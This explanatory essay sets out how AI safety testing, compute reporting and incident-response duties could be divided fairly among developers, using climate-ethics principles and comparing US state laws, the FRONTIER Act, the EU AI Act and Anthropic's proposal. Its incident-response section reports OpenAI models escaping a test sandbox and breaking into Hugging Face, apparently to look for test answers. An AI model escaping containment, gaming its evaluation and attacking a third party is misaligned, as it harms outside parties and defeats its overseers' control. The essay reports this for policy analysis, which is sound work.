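# Allocating safety testing and reporting duties fairly among AI developers

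## Which duties can be shared, and what a fair share means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A frontier developer is a company or other body that has trained or begun training one. Few such developers exist because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed noteworthy frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the much smaller DeepSeek.

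Governments now expect AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report how much computing power went into them, and respond when something goes wrong. This takes money and skilled staff, and developers differ greatly in how much of each they have. Deciding who does the work and who pays is a problem of fair division. Philosophers have studied such problems for decades, most closely in the case of climate change, and much of the vocabulary below comes from the climate literature.

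### The three duties

Safety testing is an attempt to find out whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Developers test their own models, and some also bring in third-party assessors, outside bodies that test a model or audit a developer's safety practices. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

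Compute reporting means telling a public authority how much computation went into training a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says this threshold is under review. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. That period can start earlier, once it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

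Incident response covers noticing that a model has done harm, stopping it, tracing the cause and telling the people who need to know. In the best-known case, from July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

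### Own-model duties and common costs

Some testing and reporting duties apply to one model and its developer. These own-model duties can't be divided, so each developer must meet them in full. For example, under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as published on the legal database CounselStack, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident involving its own frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. If two developers each have an incident, each must file a full report. Each developer must also test its own model, because a clean result for one company's model is very little evidence about another's.

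The same law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to do some work once for everyone. It must set up the reporting channel, review the reports it receives and, from January 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year. The cost of this work is a common one that can be split among developers.

Many proposals mix common costs with own-model duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that each model be independently tested during training, development and deployment. Writing the standards is a common cost, while testing a particular model is an own-model duty.

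The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* separates the question of who should act from the question of who should bear the cost. Its example is a poor country that ought to adopt clean technology while richer countries pay for it. Likewise, a small developer may be the only body that can open up its model for testing, while a government or a pooled fund pays for the tests. Classifying a duty as "own-model" therefore establishes who must get the work done, but not who must pay for it. Without another arrangement, the developer pays.

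### When one developer defaults

A developer may also fail to do the work it owes. Caney (2016) explains the consequences of such a default in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*. A just scheme gives the people at risk the protection they are entitled to, requires no more total effort than that protection needs, and divides the effort justly. If one party does not contribute, either the protection falls short or someone else does more than their fair share.

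Caney lists six possible responses when some parties default on their duties. One can settle for a less ambitious target, or have others take on extra work. One can tolerate side effects on third parties that would not normally be allowed, or let the victims impose burdens on the defaulter. One can give up another moral ideal, such as protecting wild nature. Or one can change the incentives so that fewer parties default in future.

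Philosophers disagree about whether people must do more when others do less. Peter Singer holds that they must. L. J. Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller reply that such a principle punishes the conscientious. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that the result is unfair but blames those who don't do their share. Two children are drowning, and each of two swimmers could easily save one. If one swimmer does nothing and the other barely manages to save both, the idle swimmer has failed a child and has also wronged the rescuer by dumping a burden on her. The rescuer was still right to go back for the second child. Anja Karnein defended a duty to take up the slack in The Journal of Philosophy (2014). As Finley reports her view, the unfairness does not weaken the duty but affects what compensation the defaulters may owe afterwards.

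When more than two parties share a duty, a defaulter has a cleverer excuse. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each able to save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three while the others watch. Each idle swimmer can point out that if he alone had helped, the rescuer would still have had to save three, so his idleness did not add to her burden. Finley answers with Alvin Goldman's idea about voting, that a person can contribute to an outcome without being decisive, as everyone who votes for the winner does. Both idle swimmers therefore share the blame. A developer that did not contribute to a pooled safety fund could try the same excuse, and the same answer would apply.

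How far the rescue cases apply depends on the duty. If one developer does not pay into a common fund, the others can make up the shortfall by paying more. But if it does not test its own model, rivals can do little because they have no access to the model, and the public bears the risk. Incident response falls between the two. Hugging Face did work that OpenAI might have been expected to do, but Finley's complaint holds only where the failure was blameworthy, and it is unclear whether tracing an attack a few days late was.

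### Shares

For a common cost, the definition is short. Call the cost C and number the developers 1 to n. Developer i's share, s_i, is a fraction between 0 and 1, and its payment is s_i × C. The shares must satisfy

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

so that the payments add up to exactly C. Suppose that three developers need a test suite costing $12 million and have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They pay $6 million, $3.6 million and $2.4 million. If the third decides that its share is really 0.1, the shares add up to 0.9 and $1.2 million is missing.

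Finley uses "fair share" for what a party would have to do if everyone complied, and that usage is worth keeping. When the third developer underpays and the other two make up the difference, they pay more than their fair shares, which haven't changed, and the third developer owes them the excess.

Setting the size of each developer's share also requires a basis, meaning a measured quantity such as revenue or training compute, and an allocation rule, the formula that turns the basis into shares. The right basis depends on one's view of fairness.

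### Four principles of fairness

A Prindle Institute article (2022) on who should pay into a fund for climate damage discusses equal contributions and three principles of justice: the polluter pays, the beneficiary pays, and those able to pay do so. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* says that climate ethicists have largely converged on these three principles. All four ideas can also be applied to AI.

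Equal shares are simple. They require no measurement that a company could manipulate, and they give each payer the same claim to a say in how the money is spent. But they ignore differences in company size. If the six companies in the White House agreement split a $60 million test suite equally, each would pay $10 million, a small expense for Google. A start-up that joined as the seventh would owe about $8.6 million, which could bankrupt it.

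Under the polluter-pays principle, AI developers would pay in proportion to the risk they create. The principle rests on the common belief that people should answer for what they do, and it gives developers a reason to create less risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a standard objection, that it is unfair to charge people for harms they could not have foreseen, and the reply that ignorance is no excuse once the warnings are public. OpenAI would struggle to plead ignorance over the July attack, since its first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, told KQED that the job had included working on this very danger. The principle is harder to apply to developers that no longer exist, just as climate ethics struggles with emitters who have died. A company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download and then goes bankrupt may have created more risk than any of its rivals, yet it will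 pay nothing.

The ability-to-pay principle considers only means. A given sum is a smaller burden on a rich company, which is also more likely to pay it. McLaughlin, in a thesis on climate burdens, adds that ability to pay can serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. Something similar may be true of AI, where the richest developers have often trained the largest models. But the correlation is loose. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and a rule based on total wealth could charge it more than a poorer company with a far more dangerous model. *Introducing climate ethics* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that if payment isn't tied to causing the problem, it is unclear why the payer owes anything. It also warns that the principle can create perverse incentives when a party became able to pay by doing something valuable.

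The last way to divide the duties is by benefit. The Prindle Institute explains this with a shared kitchen, in which one roommate cooks a four-course dinner for friends and leaves a pile of dishes. The cook made the mess, but it seems reasonable that the friends should help wash up because they ate the food. Similarly, whoever profits from AI should help pay to make it safe, whether or not they built the riskiest models. But a party can be harmed by an activity it benefits from. Hugging Face makes money from the spread of AI models, so under a strict benefit rule it would have to pay part of the cost of cleaning up an attack on itself.

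### Why each developer spends too little

Even developers that agree on a principle for sharing safety duties have a reason to do less than their share. Safety work by one company often protects its competitors too, since a disaster at any of them could lead to lost customers and emergency regulation for all. Each can therefore benefit from the others' spending without contributing, which economists call free-riding.

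In this invented example, two developers, A and B, buy safety work in blocks of $10 million. Both benefit equally from the total, whoever pays, and each block helps less than the one before.

| Combined spending | Gain to each developer |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $14 million |
| $20 million | $25 million |
| $30 million | $33 million |
| $40 million | $39 million |
| $50 million | $43 million |

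Suppose A and B have each bought one block. Each ends up with $25 million minus $10 million, or $15 million. Neither buys a third block, because it would cost $10 million and bring its buyer only $8 million more. If each bought two blocks, each would end up with $39 million minus $20 million, or $19 million. Both would prefer that, but it would not last. If B buys two blocks, A does best by buying none and keeping the full $25 million. B is left with $5 million and cannot do better by cutting back, because with one block it would have $4 million. Cohen worried about this outcome in the rescue debate, because a person tempted to do nothing can count on "those with tenderer consciences" to make up the deficit.

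Real competition can make the outcome worse than the table shows, since a developer that slows down to test may lose customers to one that does not. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that competition gives AI companies an incentive to race ahead and neglect thorough safety practices. But they add that a good safety record can lower a company's legal liability, a gain it does not share with rivals. If every block saved its buyer an extra $3 million in this way, A and B would buy a third block between them but still not a fourth.

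The obvious remedy is a binding agreement to buy two blocks each. Competition law can hinder agreements between rivals, which is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an antitrust waiver for coordination on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

### Does fairness matter if safety is at stake?

Someone who fears a catastrophe may think these distinctions are unimportant. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Compared with harm on that scale, it hardly matters whether one rich company pays a few million dollars too much. In an emergency this is surely right, and Finley and Karnein would agree that companies should do the work first and argue about compensation later.

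But a standing rule can protect people only if it wins support and the parties then keep to it. Climate negotiations show how readily a party will refuse a burden that it thinks is unfair, or finds it useful to call unfair. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* notes that Donald Trump appealed to fairness when defending US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and that India's climate plan said that countries striving to grow "cannot be made to feel guilty" about development. Fairness may have been a pretext in either case, so a fairer treaty might not have changed the outcome, but it would have made the refusal harder to defend.

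The record for AI is shorter and bears less directly on fairness. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, he objected that it covered only the most expensive and largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". His argument was about safety, but it also concerned who should carry the duties. The replacement, SB 53, became law a year later, only after its sponsors had softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED. When legislators asked about the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026, a state official told them it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

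## Which developers are covered, and what each must do

Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI must first define which developers a law covers. Most have used two kinds of measurement. The computing power used to make a model roughly indicates how dangerous it might be, and the developer's revenue or spending indicates what it can afford. A threshold is the level of such a measurement at which a duty begins. Several thresholds in a law sort developers into tiers, and all developers in a tier have the same duties.

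### The laws and proposals compared

Three US states have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and both call a developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois followed with SB 315, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as similar to the other two laws, differing mainly in its independent third-party audits. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would go further by making big developers hire outside evaluators every four months, according to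 The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July, Obernolte introduced a revised version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has not become law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it passed, it would override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so its tiers would replace theirs (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

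Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. The table compares it with the laws and the FRONTIER Act. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

| Law or proposal | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a short report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| | Large: also over $500 million revenue last year | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report regularly on risks from internal use |
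| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | As in California |
| | Large: also over $500 million revenue last year | As in California; also register with the state and pay towards its costs |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Transparency duties similar to those above, plus independent audits |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; have a copyright policy; summarise the training data |
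| | Systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce its risks; report serious incidents; keep it secure |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; obey emergency orders |
| | Large: also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on internal use; register and pay a fee |
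| | Very large: also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed body to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10^25 FLOP, and either over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Test for four catastrophic risks; publish a framework and six-monthly risk reports; hire an independent evaluator; run a security programme; report incidents |

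Whether a developer must pass both money tests or just one matters as much as the amounts. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, while Anthropic's proposal requires only one.

Companies can't escape the revenue tests by putting their AI work into a small subsidiary, because the American laws also count the revenue of affiliates. New York's definition of an affiliate covers both direct and indirect control, while the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that may leave out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, which is surely a drafting mistake.

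### Three imaginary developers

Suppose that three companies have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

- The giant earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI.
- The laboratory earns nothing. It spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money on AI and has not yet released a product.
- The start-up used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the line. It earns $10 million a year and spends $100 million a year on AI.

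| | Giant | Laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Large | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, once it offers the model in the EU | Systemic risk, once it offers the model in the EU |
| June 2026 draft | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

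The giant is in the top tier under every scheme. The start-up's position varies most. In the EU it would have the same kinds of duties as the giant, because the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk does not depend on revenue. Under Anthropic's proposal it would have no duties. The laboratory spends twenty times as much on AI as the start-up, but only Anthropic's proposal puts them in different classes.

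### The jump at each threshold

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties. The start-up, whose largest model used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, must publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and the Secretary of Commerce can order it to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

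None of this requires the start-up to test its model for catastrophic risk. Its public report must include any risk assessments made under its safety framework, but only large developers need to have a framework. New York's law doesn't require this testing either. A start-up there must state which languages its model supports, but it need not test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

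The federal bill sets heavy penalties even for developers at this tier, whose paperwork is light. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the start-up published its report thirty days late, the maximum fine would be $30 million, as much as it earns in three years, though a court could well impose less. In New York, the RAISE Act's clause on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so a small one has duties but faces no fine under that clause for neglecting them.

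The next threshold brings much more work. Suppose the start-up grows until it has spent $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million within 36 months. Once the law has been in force for a year, the start-up has 90 days from reaching that point to write and publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor, who checks every year whether it follows the framework. It must normally send the government a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally. It must also register and pay a fee, and it may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has done so.

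Very large developers, the top tier, must hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The verification organisation also judges whether the framework is adequate, and it reports to the government at least every six months. Very large developers still need the annual audit, because "each higher tier carries every lower tier's duties" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

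Jumps like these can distort a company's decisions. For example, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion over 36 months and earned $49 million would become a large developer, with all the duties of that tier, if it signed one more contract worth $2 million. If the extra audits and staff cost more than $2 million a year, the laboratory would do better to turn the customer away, or to delay the sale until some older revenue drops out of the 36-month window. Delaying could work because the bill reapplies the test on the first day of every month.

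With three tiers, a developer's duties at least increase in steps. Anthropic's proposal has a single tier, so a developer goes from no duties to the full set at once, including independent evaluation and a security programme. A company close to the threshold would therefore have more to gain from staying below it. But the sums involved are so large that few companies would limit their growth to avoid an audit, and an investor would probably object if one did.

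### The laboratory without revenue

The June discussion draft had a simpler test. The law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft was aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the draft, gives the scope as roughly 10^26 operations and $500 million a year. Of the frontier measures the commentary lists, only the whistleblower protections applied to the whole industry.

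Under that draft, a company could spend $2 billion a year on frontier models and owe no safety framework or audit as long as it sold nothing, because money from investors is not revenue.

The July bill closes most of this gap. It lowers the revenue test for a large developer to $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the old figure. It also adds the spending test of $1 billion over the same period. The June draft would not have covered a laboratory that has earned $80 million from an early product and spent $6 billion, but under the July bill it is a large developer.

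A laboratory with no revenue still avoids the higher tiers, because a developer must pass both tests to fall into them. Once a company has spent $1 billion, the revenue test's only effect is to exempt companies that have earned $50 million or less. The sponsors may have wanted to spare charities or publicly funded research centres. New York does that directly, by exempting academic research at its accredited universities and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

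The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. An unreleased model could be stolen or escape its developer's control. But the duty to publish a report begins only when a developer makes a model available to others, so the laboratory would have to file little more than incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could still order it to stop work in an emergency, but without a framework, an audit or quarterly summaries, officials might not learn of the emergency in time.

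Deleting the revenue test from the middle tier would solve the problem. The laboratory would become a large developer, and the start-up, with $300 million of spending over three years, would stay in its current tier. Anthropic's use of "or" has the same effect on these two companies.

The July bill also lets out some companies that the June draft would have covered. For example, a retailer might earn $600 million a year from its shops, train one model above 10^26 FLOP for its own use, and spend $400 million on AI over three years. New York would class it as large because its law counts revenue from any source. The FRONTIER Act puts the retailer in the lowest tier because it spends too little on AI. Anthropic's proposal, which counts only revenue from AI, leaves it out altogether. That seems right if the aim is to find companies that specialise in frontier models, but the retailer could easily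 afford the extra duties.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Any number in a statute will become outdated, so the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower any of them.

There is a good case for raising the thresholds. Developers use more computing power every year, and its price keeps falling, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies. The best models now use around 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A model at 10^26 is already well behind them, and a government office with few experts may prefer to concentrate on the leaders. Inflation also lowers the real value of thresholds set in dollars. A power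 only to raise thresholds gives small companies some certainty too, since no official can extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

The argument for lowering the compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can give real help with a biological weapon, and that better methods halve this amount every year. By 2029 a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the law's threshold. The halving time is invented, but Anthropic also expects that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

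Both trends can be real. Which matters more depends on whether a model's danger depends on how far it trails the best models. If defenders use the best models to protect against weaker ones, a model far behind the leaders may do little harm, and the threshold for coverage can rise with the frontier. This might be true of cyberattacks, where defenders can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws first. It is less plausible for biological weapons, since a model that can help make a pathogen does not become harmless when a better model appears.

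The bill's instructions to the Under Secretary are hard to reconcile with this one-way power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are the main reason a lower compute threshold might be needed, but an Under Secretary who concluded that 5 × 10^25 was the right figure could publish that finding and not act on it. The states probably could not fill the gap either, because the bill would override their frontier laws.

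The European Commission has more freedom. It can move its compute threshold in either direction, and it can classify an individual model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the threshold. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". A power to lower the American threshold could have similar safeguards, such as a long notice period and a right to challenge the decision in court.

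### Would a lower line sweep in start-ups?

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He predicted in a post, carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, according to EconoTimes, he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

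He is right that the compute threshold is low. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million, and one of 10^25 about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, so a threshold based on compute alone would soon cover a large number of young companies.

But Anthropic's published proposal covered a developer only if, besides meeting the compute test, it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trains a $14 million model and earns $30 million is far below both figures. The proposal adjusted the $500 million for inflation, so rising prices alone would not bring small companies in.

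The leaked draft seems to follow the June framework. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version last edited on 29 September combined the 10^25 threshold with a $500 million revenue test. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the framework, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the two tests work together as they did in June, Sacks's warning is wrong about ordinary start-ups.

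It has more force for medium-sized companies. A software firm might earn $600 million a year from AI features and train a modest model of its own at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have all the same duties as the giant, including independent evaluation and risk reports every six months, though its model used about a fiftieth of the computing power of the leaders' models. As training gets cheaper, more such firms will cross the compute line, and the revenue test will almost entirely determine who is covered. So Sacks's "eventually" is fair, even if his "most of Silicon Valley" is not. A threshold of 10^26 would spare the software firm for now, but it would miss any dangerous model built with less compute.

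### Should small developers be exempt?

Anthropic has long favoured exempting smaller developers. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company now favours a revenue threshold of $500 million, which would exempt more firms. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that start-ups are "less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

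The second half of that argument depends on fixed costs. If a safety framework and an audit cost every company $2 million a year, they take 0.01% of the giant's revenue and 20% of the start-up's. Such a rule could drive small companies out of the market and leave a few large ones in control of AI. That would also be bad for safety if weaker competition made it harder for customers to leave a careless developer.

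Low revenue is poor evidence that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is safe. Start-ups rarely build powerful models, but one that has passed that threshold is no longer a typical start-up, so the danger of its model should be judged against that of other models above the threshold. A small company may even pose more risk than a large one, since it has fewer people to guard its model against theft.

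The opposing view is that a dangerous model calls for the same duties whoever builds it. The victims of an attack are no better off because the developer was small. The American laws define catastrophic risk without reference to the company's size. In the RAISE Act's findings, the legislature calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the act assigns its heavier duties by revenue. Anthropic likewise wants regulators to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", but this principle applies only to covered models. If the giant and the start-up released equally capable models, only the giant would have to test its model for catastrophic risk.

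This view is stronger for testing. Exempting a small developer from registration or quarterly summaries deprives the public of some information, but exempting it from testing may mean that nobody discovers what its model can do until someone misuses it. A better rule would require every developer above the compute line to run a basic test for dangerous capabilities, and would apply the heavier duties to any developer whose model failed, regardless of revenue.

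The start-up need not pay for the test. In its proposal, Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, to keep them financially independent of the companies they assess. The same money could cover a first test for developers below a certain revenue.

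## Measuring developers by compute, revenue, spending and capability

A developer has to measure itself to know whether a threshold applies. Auditors already check the accounts that revenue figures come from, but training compute has no similarly established accounting practice. Two honest engineers can calculate different totals for the same model, depending on which work they count.

### How a developer reports its compute

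The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Developers allocate chips in advance, so they can predict roughly how much computation a model will take. The Commission expects them to make that estimate before the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then. Otherwise, the developer has to track the total during training and after release, because any further training it does on the model adds to the same count.

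In the notification, the developer gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it arrived at that figure. The developer can also argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests and should be exempt from the stricter duties. It must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission treats a dangerous model as a systemic-risk model even if its safeguards are good.

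The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The United States briefly had a reporting duty too. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about the most powerful models they were training, and the Commerce Department drew up detailed reporting requirements. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act would bring back some federal reporting.

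Developers may regard the compute figure as commercially sensitive. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) explains that it could show rivals how capable a coming model will be and what it costs to build. He thinks regulators should weigh that harm against the public benefit, and that companies can give the most sensitive details to a government alone. Reporting the figure takes little work, because a company about to start such an expensive training run already knows it.

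### Counting the compute of one model

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It will train the model on 7 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

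For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of 6. Here the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose this takes a modest 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12% of the final total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported estimates of 10 to 20% for all the work after pre-training, and many observers expected the proportion to rise.

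The developer also uses an existing model of the same size to generate 3 trillion tokens of training data and keeps the best tenth, which is already included in the 7 trillion tokens. Generating text needs no correction step, so it takes only two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^24 |
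| Writing synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.9 × 10^24, or about 1.1 × 10^25 |

The model now exceeds the notification threshold because of how the Commission wants developers to count synthetic data. It wants them to include the compute used to generate all of it, even the samples they discard, because they had to generate the bad samples to find the good ones. If only the tenth that the developer kept counted, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer would not have to submit a notification.

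Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the internet. That reason does not apply to a developer's own data, which it can recognise. Yet read literally, the rule would let the developer in the example lower its total to 9.7 × 10^24 by publishing its practice material.

The Commission also accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer might honestly have estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which allows for a true total of up to 11.7 × 10^24, and not have notified anyone because the estimate was below the 10^25 threshold. It must record its assumptions, and deliberately choosing a low figure would break the rule, but an official would find it hard to prove that the choice was deliberate. The margin matters only near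 the threshold, since a 30% error could not put a model trained with 10^27 FLOP below 10^25.

A second formula provides a check. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. With 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40% of that, the pre-training run would last about 24 days. If the developer's records showed the same chips busy for 60 days, the other 36 or so days would need an explanation. Belfield proposes a broader version of this check, in which governments compare a run's length, compute, data and expected capability to see whether they are consistent.

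Developers may leave out the compute they use to test a finished model. This is sensible, because otherwise a careful developer could cross the threshold by testing more. They may also leave out compute used for research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a better training method. That wording will cause trouble as AI agents take over more of the research. If an agent runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself, the exemption may no longer cover them, and the developer could have to count much more compute for the same discovery.

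### Modified and distilled models

Many companies take a finished model and train it further, for example on medical texts. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that adds 8 × 10^24 (27%) stays below the threshold, while one that adds 1.1 × 10^25 (37%) must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large.

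The test gives an odd result when the company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the general threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that added 8 × 10^24 would now be a provider, even though its model is the same. The original developer could free it from those duties by disclosing the original model's compute, but has little reason to.

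Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them reaching the one-third threshold. The Commission does have some discretion, because its criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that.

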